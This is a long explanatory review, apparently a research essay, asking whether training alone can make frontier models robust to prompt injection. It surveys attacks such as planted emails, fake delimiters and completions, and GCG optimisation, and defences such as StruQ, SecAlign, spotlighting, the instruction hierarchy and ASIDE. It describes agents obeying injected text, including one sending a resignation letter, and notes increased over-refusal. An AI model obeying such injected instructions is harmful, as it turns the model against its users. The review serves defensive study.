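# Will frontier models become robust enough to prompt injection that separate instruction and data channels are unnecessary?

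## What prompt injection is and what is being forecast

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone places a command in text that the model is only supposed to read, and the model obeys it. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, when developers were using that model for tasks such as translation. The attack has become more dangerous since then because models now run as agents that browse the web, open files, send email and buy things for their users. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent may be able to use its permissions. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text is in a web page, an email or a tool result and the attacker never talks to the system. Jagielski (2025), in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, distinguishes prompt injection, in which a third party turns the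 model against its user, from jailbreaking, in which the user's own prompt is malicious.

### A summary of an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise twelve unread emails. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the statement, but not if it merely mentions the instruction in its summary or leaves it out. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar attack on the company's browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

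The cause is how text reaches the model. Software joins everything into one string: the developer's standing instructions (the system text), the user's request, and the tool result with the twelve emails. It then splits the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model takes in this sequence of numbers and repeatedly predicts the next one.

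Markers divide the row into messages. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, token 200006 opens a message, a word or two then give the role (developer, user, assistant, or the name of a tool), token 200008 marks the start of the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The inbox request would become a developer message with the standing instructions, a user message with the request, the assistant's call to the email tool, and a message under the tool's name containing all twelve emails, including the stranger's sentence. An opening marker and the word "assistant" would follow, and the model would begin to write. Within the messages, the token numbers don't show where the text came from. In OpenAI's sample conversation, the digit 2 is token 17 in both the model's private reasoning and its answer, and it would also be token 17 in a stranger's email.

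These markers are role tags, and ordinary code protects them against forgery. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the provider's software inserts the tags, and that a tag typed by a user becomes ordinary characters. The stranger therefore cannot close the tool message early and open a counterfeit user message. But no code makes the model treat text under a tool tag as data rather than instructions. OpenAI's guide gives an order of precedence for conflicts (system, developer, user, assistant, tool), which the model follows only as far as it has been trained to. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) named this kind of trained ranking. An instruction hierarchy makes the model less likely to forward the bank statement. People disagree about how much less likely it can become and whether that will be enough.

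### The comparison with SQL injection

On the day he named prompt injection, Willison compared it to a much older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program takes a command to look up a user, adds whatever the visitor typed into the username box, and sends the result to the database. An attacker can type a "username" that contains a closing quotation mark followed by a second command, such as one that deletes the whole table. The database receives one string and runs both commands.

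Programmers can reliably prevent this attack with a parameterised query. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the username, and sends the username separately. The database sets the command's structure before the value goes in, so it can only compare that value with the usernames it holds. The malicious text matches no username, so it has no effect.

A language model has no equivalent step, because no component determines the command before the emails arrive. In December 2025, David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and therefore doubted that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely.

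Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point in mathematical form. Current language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text updates its internal state by drawing on other positions, a process known as attention. For a position *c* whose state feeds into a decision such as whether to call a tool, the update is a sum with two parts:

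h(c) = Σ over trusted j of α(c,j)·W·h(j) + Σ over untrusted j of α(c,j)·W·h(j)

Here h(j) is the state at position *j*, W is a matrix of learned numbers, and the weight α(c,j) sets how much position *c* takes from position *j*. The user's request contributes to the first part and the stranger's email to the second. The decision depends on a single vector that combines both.

Could the network at least work out afterwards which text was which? Pant and colleagues use a standard result from statistics. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector errs at the rate

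P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical internal states to 1 when their states never overlap. The error is zero only when TV is exactly 1. With a further argument that finite training cannot cover every way of encoding a text, they conclude that no mechanism inside such a network can guarantee perfect prevention.

That conclusion depends on an overlap that is obvious only for raw tokens, since the same word has the same vector wherever it comes from. For states deeper in the network, where the role tags have already had their effect, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it. The formula also allows very small error rates. For example, at a TV of 0.999, the detector is wrong once in 2,000 cases. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but the actual failure rate has to be measured by experiment.

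A second difference from SQL, which better engineering will not remove, is that an email often should change what an assistant does, whereas a username should never change what a query does. Agents also pick up legitimate instructions from tool descriptions and add-ons as they work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and other organisations, concedes that agents should often follow such instructions. It calls for a deterministic mechanism, which parameterised queries do not need, to determine when following them is safe.

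### Where the channels can be separated

A system has separate channels if it keeps instructions and data apart, so that data cannot act as instructions. Designers can attempt this at three points. The simplest is the prompt, where role tags or other delimiters label each stretch of text. Labels are easy to add, but how well they work depends on the model's training.

In-model separation builds the distinction between instructions and data into the network. In *ASIDE* (2025), a token gets one vector when it arrives as part of an instruction and a different one when it arrives as data. Fake delimiters in an email don't defeat this, because the software that feeds the model picks the vector according to the text's source. The method works only where that software can identify which text is instruction and which is data when it arrives. It also gives a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query,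 because the network receives a much clearer signal about each token's source, but the later layers still mix instructions with data and may not use that signal.

System-level separation leaves the model unchanged and puts ordinary software around it. In the design Willison proposed in April 2023, a privileged model takes the user's request and holds the tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An instruction hidden in that text may still corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but that model cannot send an email. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) review 78 papers on attacks and defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and divide the defences in much the same way, into text, model and execution levels.

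The forecast that separate channels will become unnecessary means something different at each of these points. No one prominent wants to abolish role tags, so for the prompt it means only that labels and training will be enough. For the neural network, it means that labs will not have to redesign their models. For the surrounding software, it is the much bolder claim that a company could give an assistant its mail, files and an open network connection, and rely on the model's judgement to reject instructions from strangers.

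### Three forecasts

Some people expect training to be enough to protect models against prompt injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) described a model that resisted injection by itself as the cleanest solution, since every agent built on it would inherit the protection, but called the approach unrealistic. By the summer of 2026 it looked much more realistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5, a new frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time), had failed in all 129 browser scenarios of a test. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

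Improving model capability is another argument for the same forecast. A model needs understanding to recognize that a stranger's email has no authority over the user's bank statements, and models understand more with each generation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, but says this will not always be feasible or cost-effective.

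Others put their hopes in new architectures. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, wrote that some researcher will find out how to separate the data path from the control path, but gave no date. Hardware offers a precedent. Processors once ran any bytes that an attacker slipped into memory, until manufacturers added a way to mark regions of memory as data that the chip must never execute. Pant and colleagues list designs to which their theorem does not apply, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and attention that structurally bars untrusted positions from the computations that control actions. Any such design is difficult because untrusted data must still affect the output. A model summarizing emails, for example, has to use their content without obeying instructions in them.

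The remaining forecast is that prompt injection will persist, for which supporters give different reasons. *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of attacks, reports broad agreement among researchers that the problem is "not solvable, only containable". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data, because attackers repeatedly beat such defences in image recognition and later in language models. That history is a good reason for caution, but evidence from 2026 could still weaken the conjecture. Another argument is that small models tuned for a single task, such as sorting or extracting text, will keep reading much of the world's untrusted text because they are cheaper, however well frontier models resist injection.

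*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even perfect separation of instructions and data would miss many attacks. In one example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the statement is true, which the agent cannot determine from the email alone. The agent will pay fraudsters if it accepts all such statements and refuse legitimate refunds if it ignores them.

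To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority that the user might never have granted. Two of Meta's injection detectors could hardly distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a separate experiment, an automated attacker that forged this sort of context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant on which fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks had worked.

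Much depends on what counts as prompt injection. If the term includes deceiving a model with false claims, no training or architecture will end it, just as clerks will presumably go on paying refunds on forged approvals. Under the narrower definition, in which the model obeys text it was only meant to read, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument does not settle the question.

### What "robust enough" has to mean

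A model is robust enough to prompt injection when the rate at which attacks still succeed is tolerable, given the expected number of attempts and the harm one success would do. That rate need not be zero, since no one expects other software to never fail. The prediction market question *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* uses Linux and Chrome as its standard, which people generally agree are hard to break despite their flaws.

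The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Call it *p*. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 100 attempts and about 63% over 1,000. Keeping that chance to 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a *p* of roughly one in 100,000.

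Real attempts are not independent, and published tests show how much this matters. The security firm Gray Swan tested several models against both single and repeated attack attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results for the later models.

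| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates attack success in every row, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed early in some scenarios and never in others, so extra attempts on the hard ones add little. If no attack ever worked in 37% of the scenarios, the share with a successful attack could not exceed 63%, however many attempts the testers made.

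Outside a test, the error can go in the opposite direction. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text against the particular defence after each failure, so *p* rises with each attempt. A static benchmark, a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed, does not measure this rise. An attacker can also send the same text to many people. If a million assistants each read it and *p* is 0.1%, the expected number of successes is 1,000, whether or not the attempts are independent.

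The harm a successful attack does matters as much as how often attacks succeed. Most users could put up with an occasional misleading line in a summary, but not with a forwarded bank statement. Software can cap the harm with a deterministic limit, a rule in ordinary code that holds whatever the model outputs. OpenAI compares this with customer service, where a manipulative caller may well talk an employee into a refund, but the payment system limits how much the employee can give away.

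Where no such cap exists and the damage would be permanent, even a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence of safety. Willison (2026) made this point in June about a case in which some 6,000 attempts had failed, advising against putting a system into production if an injection could do irreversible damage. By the formula, if one attempt in 2,000 succeeded on average, 6,000 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. The next attacker may also be more skilled than anyone who tried.

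## 2022 to 2024: Calls for separate inputs, and training as a substitute

Five days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, asked AI companies for an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. He sketched a request to GPT-3 in which an "Instructions" field would hold the developer's command to translate a text into French and an "input" field would hold the text. The model would treat the two fields independently, so it would translate any command in the input field and never obey it. OpenAI already offered an editing interface with a similar pair of fields, but it did not give this protection.

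Developers were proposing an easier fix, in which another model checks the text for attacks. Willison pointed to an injection by Marco Bueno that addressed both models, telling one what to output and the other to report nothing wrong. A detector also blocks innocent text, such as a blog post about prompt injection that someone wants translated. And if a filter stops 99% of attacks, attackers will keep looking until they find the other 1%. Willison accepted that 95% might be good enough for some applications, but he would trust only an enforced separation of instructions and data. He suspected this would be very hard to build, since the vendors knew about the problem and would presumably have fixed it already if the fix were easy.

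The simplest substitute was to put delimiters around the untrusted text. A 2023 course on prompt writing, made in partnership with OpenAI, recommended triple backticks to mark the text the model should summarise. The model receives delimiters as tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, showed that they give little protection. An attacker can type the delimiters too. Software can prevent this by stripping them out or choosing random ones, but Willison also had an attack that didn't use them. His text contained what looked like a finished summary and then a new request, which the model followed.

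*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) later measured a stronger form of this trick, in which the fake answer came with the application's own delimiters. It worked in 96% of cases against an undefended Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta. It still worked in 85% of cases when the data was enclosed in backticks, and in 83% when the prompt warned the model not to obey commands in the data.

### A proposal for separate encoders

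An early LessWrong post, *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks*, traced the problem to how models such as GPT keep the prompt, the text to be processed and their own output in a single sequence. Training a model to obey instructions in one part of the sequence tends to make it obey them in the other parts too. An encoder-decoder model, often used for translation, has two stacks of layers with different weights. The encoder reads the source text, and the decoder writes the output, using attention to draw on the encoder's results.

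The post proposed adding a second encoder, so that one would read the trusted prompt and the other the untrusted text. The decoder would use different attention heads (the units that fetch information from other positions) for each encoder. Trainers would then reward the model for obeying the prompt and penalise it for obeying the text. In the post's example, the prompt is an instruction to translate the text into French, and the text opens with a request for a Russian translation. The correct output is a French translation of the whole text, including that request.

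A model built this way would ignore instructions in its own output, which may make it worse at reasoning step by step, so the post recommended it for scanning untrusted text and not as a general assistant. A simpler variant would reserve one number in each token's vector to mark the token's source: +1 for the prompt, −1 for the input and −0.5 for the output. *ASIDE* later tested a related idea.

An expert the post's author consulted thought that ordinary models could learn to tell instructions from data themselves. The expert argued that if nobody can forge the delimiters, two neurons are enough to signal whether a token comes before or after one. The author replied that this signal would appear only after the second or third layer, and only if training had formed the circuit exactly. Training could perhaps make it 99.99% reliable, but an attacker would search for the other 0.01% of cases.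 The author conceded that building the label into the network guarantees only that every layer receives it, and that the model might still obey text labeled as data.

### The telephone comparison

In May 2024 Schneier compared language models to the telephone network of the 1960s. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone then could make free calls, because the switches took their commands from the same line that carried voices. Changing the tones, complicating them or trying to keep them secret never stopped the whole class of tricks. Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, stopped them by sending commands on a separate channel.

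Schneier expected a researcher to someday separate instructions from data in AI systems too. Until then, he expected only piecemeal defences, because data is supposed to affect how a language model behaves, unlike a telephone switch.

Telephone companies had also tried an intermediate step, moving the control tones to frequencies above those of speech but keeping them on the same wire. Ordinary conversation no longer set off the switches by accident, but a person with the right whistle could still do it on purpose. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, describes this step and compares its own defence to it.

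### Spotlighting

Spotlighting changes untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, so that it looks different from the instructions, and explains the change to the model in the system text. It requires no training. The weakest version puts delimiters at each end of the email. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole email. The encoding version rewrites the email in base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model decodes it.

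Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a command to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply abandoned the task altogether. In one comparison, about 60% of attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence. A warning in the system text made almost no difference, delimiters halved the rate, and datamarking cut it to 3.1%. In question answering, the rate with datamarking was 8.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% for GPT-4. Encoding lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates further, to 0.0% on summaries and 1.8% on questions.

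Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them badly because the model made mistakes in decoding. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models. But their best figures for encoding come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of those attacks may have failed only because the model couldn't decode them.

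Hines and colleagues assumed that an attacker would obtain the system text and imitate the mark, so they proposed picking a new mark at random for each request. If the mark is *k* characters long and the software chooses each character from *N* symbols, the chance of guessing it is 1/N^k. With 50 symbols and five characters, that is one in 312.5 million. A random mark is therefore impractical to forge, but Willison's fake summary had succeeded without forging a mark.

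It is less clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suggested that the marks might move the data into a different region of the model's internal representations, but said they did not really know. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Based on its experiments, Google attributed most of the benefit to broken tokenisation, in which the marks split up the phrases that trigger the attack, so the model no longer receives the usual tokens for them. If so, spotlighting works more by garbling commands than by labelling their source. Google expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages because it relies on broken tokenisation.

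### StruQ: reserved delimiters

Chen and colleagues combined delimiters with training. In their system, StruQ, an application submits the prompt and the data separately, as Willison had asked. Ordinary code then joins them, placing reserved tokens before the prompt, the data and the response. The code also deletes from the data any string that would turn into one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until no such strings remain, since removing one can join the two halves of another.

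The model must then learn what the tokens mean. Chen and colleagues started from base models, which had not yet had any training in following instructions, and used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample answers. They prepared the examples as follows:

- Half stayed as they were, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
- In about a quarter, the data ended with an instruction taken from another example.
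- In the remaining quarter, the data contained fake delimiters and a fake answer before the extra instruction, as in Willison's attack.

The training target was always the answer to the original prompt. Genuine and injected instructions came from the same collection, so the model had to learn to distinguish them by position rather than content.

For the test, Chen and colleagues took 208 tasks and added a command to the data in each, telling the model to print a particular word. The success rate of fake answers with the application's own delimiters fell from 96% to zero on both Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded much more often. In one, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, another language model rewrites the injection, using about 100 queries. Its success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to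 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the target model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the injection work, and needs 256,000 queries per task. It still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 56% on Mistral, down from 99%.

StruQ hardly affected the models' usefulness. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers to those of a reference model 67.2% of the time without StruQ and 67.6% with it. For Mistral, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. However, StruQ suits only programs that can supply the prompt and data separately. People chatting with an assistant are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions.

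### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer

Eight months later Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, offered an explanation for StruQ's weakness against automated attacks. StruQ's training minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x)

where *x* is the input with its injection and y_w is the answer to the genuine instruction. This makes the right answer more likely, but does little to make the attacker's answer less likely. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and answers of length *L*, there are V^L possible answers, and pushing one of them up barely moves any other.

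SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a Python function, the data describes the task (determine whether a number is prime), and the injection asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is a sentence about dinosaurs. Both answers come from the public dataset, where the rejected one is the correct answer to a different example, so nobody has to write attacks or judge responses by hand.

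The training uses direct preference optimisation, a method that developers also use to teach models human preferences. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the genuine answer relative to that of the injected one. The comparison with π₀ keeps the model's behaviour from changing too much. On Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the injected answer to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

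Chen and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, again with a command to print a word. Before SecAlign training, the best handwritten attack succeeded 51% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. After it, no handwritten attack succeeded. The table shows the best result from three automated attacks, including GCG.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
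| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama-7B | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 43% | 9% |

No model lost more than 0.6 percentage points in the GPT-4 comparison of answers. Two of the models were also tested on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lost two to three points. Protection depended partly on where the injection was. On a separate benchmark with 9,100 different injected tasks, attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 6.5% of the time when the injection was at the end of the data, as it always was in training, and 11.0% when it was at the beginning. Without the defense, the rates were 64.0% and 54.7%, respectively.

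These results were striking for 2024. Chen and colleagues took them as a hint that secure language models might be possible, but warned that SecAlign was not a complete solution and that untested attacks might evade it. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) broke fine-tuned defences of this type with attacks designed around the models' architecture, and in late 2025 adaptive attacks defeated a wider range of defences. The low attack success rates from this period show which defences stopped the attacks of the time, mostly on models that are now small and old.

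### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign divide text into two kinds and train the model to ignore every instruction in one of them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted several levels of authority, and a model that would still follow a lower-level instruction if it was consistent with the higher ones. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

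They needed examples of both kinds of instruction. For the kind the model should follow, they had a language model write a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They put the pieces at different levels and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

The model was usually trained to answer as if it had never seen the instructions it should not follow. For fixed tasks such as summarising, Wallace and colleagues generated these answers by running a model with an added warning to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard cases where the injection had worked anyway. Then they trained on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so that the model would behave as though the warning were always there.

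For indirect prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues took existing examples of web browsing and used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to insert text into the search results that would confuse the target model. They then trained the target model to give its original answer despite the insertions. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate. They left injections through tools other than browsing out of the training data to test whether the training would generalize to those tools.

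They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Resistance rose by up to 63% on the main tests, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system text. It rose by up to 34% on attacks left out of training, which included injections through other tools. Merely describing the hierarchy in the system text worked far less well. The model did as well as before on general ability tests, but it refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke such refusals, one using innocent questions about the system text and the other using harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

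Willison (2024) called the paper by Wallace and colleagues the most detailed work on prompt injection he had seen from OpenAI, but he did not think improved resistance was good enough against a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues also thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI put the hierarchy into GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and outside tests of it gave different results. That month, Willison (2024) reported tests by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who found that the hierarchy had little effect on common injection techniques and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Chen and colleagues placed an injection in a tool result and found that it succeeded 1% of the time. That figure is for a single handwritten attack, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and was generally the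 weakest in the SecAlign experiments. They could not run their automated attacks on GPT-4o mini because OpenAI did not release its weights.

### A channel or an imitation of one

By August 2024 most companies' interfaces had a separate field for the system text, which resembled what Willison had asked for two years earlier. But the model did not treat that text independently of the other input, and Willison added a note to his old post saying that the separate field had not proved fully reliable.

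Chen and colleagues described StruQ as separating prompts and data into two channels, and compared it to the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. The comparison holds for the code that inserts the reserved tokens, since an attacker cannot forge them, but not for how the model then processes the data. A database needs no training to keep a username out of its commands, whereas StruQ's model has to learn from examples to ignore commands in the data, and the GCG attack could still find inputs that made it fail.

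One SecAlign experiment shows the difference between training and separate channels without involving an attacker. Chen and colleagues told a model to rewrite sentences more clearly, and the sentences were themselves commands. A model with separate channels would rewrite every one. In the 50 cases they checked by hand, the undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct treated the sentence as text to rewrite 16% of the time. SecAlign training raised this to 52%, a large improvement, but the model still failed to treat the command as data in almost half the cases.

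A learned preference has an advantage over a strict channel because it can make exceptions. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-level instructions, but that this would make it much less useful. The preference may also become very strong. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data reinforces the hierarchy even where nobody intended it, because models in recorded conversations nearly always do what the system text asks. Models learn to give tool results less weight, regardless of the surrounding software. But this also makes it more important to label text correctly, since a stranger's words gain authority if software assigns them the wrong role.

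*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likens the hierarchy to a "no write up" rule from computer security, which bars a less trusted source from altering a more trusted one. An operating system can enforce such a rule by refusing any operation that breaks it, whereas training a language model only penalises violations, with heavier penalties for more serious ones. Whether this difference matters in practice depends on how rare violations become.

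The researchers who built these substitutes were still interested in separating instructions from data inside the model. Wallace and colleagues planned to try special embeddings for messages at different privilege levels. In the StruQ paper, Chen and colleagues suggested blocking attention between the prompt and the data in the network's early layers. Hines and colleagues wanted to pass control tokens to the model separately from data tokens, but saw no straightforward way to do it with the architectures of the time.

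## 2025: Separating instructions from data inside the model

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers learned in training. It looks up the embedding in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, so the word "forward" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email.

*ASIDE*, which Egor Zverev and colleagues published in March 2025, gives each word a second embedding for use when the word appears in data. It calculates this embedding by applying a fixed rotation to the first. Using a separate table for the second embeddings would double the size of the embedding layer, and training it would require a great deal of text labelled as instruction or data.

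### A rotation of 90 degrees

If E[x] is the ordinary embedding of token *x*, the model receives

e(x) = E[x] when *x* is part of an instruction

e(x) = R·E[x] when *x* is part of the data

R divides the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that "forward" was (3, 1). In the user's request it would stay (3, 1), and in the stranger's email it would become (−1, 3). The two vectors have the same length, √10, and are at right angles, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but every token's data version is still at right angles to its instruction version. The rotation adds no parameters and leaves the distances between data tokens unchanged, which preserves the relations between words that the model learned in pretraining. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on one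 model, Qwen3 8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

A model that was not trained on rotated vectors must learn to process them. *ASIDE* reports results for six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each was trained for three passes over about 52,000 examples from a version of Alpaca, which already stores the instruction and its input in separate fields. Unlike StruQ's training data, these examples contained no attacks, so any gain in resistance had to come from the change in architecture.

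For comparison, Zverev and colleagues trained the same models without the rotation. This baseline was fairly strong because it had special tokens around the instruction and the data and a prompt explaining which was which.

### The separation score

The main measure was the separation score, which Zverev had helped devise in earlier work. The test has 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. Testers add an unrelated command, called a probe, whose answer contains an easily recognised word. They put the probe in the instruction for one run and in the data for another. A model should obey it in the first position and ignore it in the second. The score is

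S = (probes obeyed in the instruction and ignored in the data) / (probes obeyed in the instruction)

If a model obeys 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction and ignores 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, its score is 75%. It gets no credit for ignoring a probe that it would have failed to carry out anyway.

Rotation raised every model's score, by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 percentage points (Mistral 7B). Usefulness hardly changed, except that Mistral followed fewer of the probes it was supposed to follow, though it did slightly better on a general test of its answers.

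Results varied more on the injection benchmarks. The table shows attack success rates on BIPIA (which hides commands in material such as emails, web pages and tables) and on the StruQ attacks, with the injection at the end of the data.

| Model | BIPIA text, baseline | BIPIA text, ASIDE | StruQ, baseline | StruQ, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 4.8% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
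| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 14.5% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% | 2.8% | 47.0% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 9.6% |

On two of the Llama models, rotation barely changed how often the StruQ attacks succeeded. When attackers could also put text before the data, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with rotation. The large gain for Qwen3 is less certain than it looks, because the attack success rate against the baseline had a standard deviation of 29 points across three training runs.

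These benchmarks are static, and nobody searched for text that would work despite the rotation, as had been done against StruQ with the GCG attack. Each test was a single exchange, with no tools and no earlier conversation. Zverev and colleagues left multi-step cases, such as an agent reading an inbox, to later work.

### Segment embeddings and labels at every layer

An earlier design, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds a vector to each token's embedding instead of rotating it. It divides text into system instructions, user instructions, data and the model's own output, and the network learns one vector for each role. The idea came from BERT, an older language model that used such vectors to tell two passages apart.

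When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on Alpaca without attacks, the average success rate of four StruQ attacks fell from 49% with special delimiters alone to 34% with segment embeddings added. When the training data included attacks, both versions blocked nearly all injections placed at the end of the data, and segment embeddings helped mainly with injections in unfamiliar positions. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the method offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

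Zverev and colleagues tested segment embeddings on the same base model with a similar set of attacks and found almost no benefit, with 44.2% of attacks succeeding, against 45.3% for their baseline. The two groups used different versions of Alpaca and different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. The disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on a gain of ten or fifteen points from a single laboratory.

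A label added at the input may also fade in later layers. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the model's internal states. On a model with segment embeddings, the classifiers were perfect at the input, but in later layers they did about as well as on an ordinary model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no such labels, Pant and colleagues found that the statistical distance between the model's states for system prompts and for user messages rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, which may account for part of that distance.

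Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore added the label again at every layer. If h(i,l) is the state of token *i* entering layer *l*, and k(i) is the token's privilege level, the layer receives

h′(i,l) = h(i,l) + s(l, k(i))

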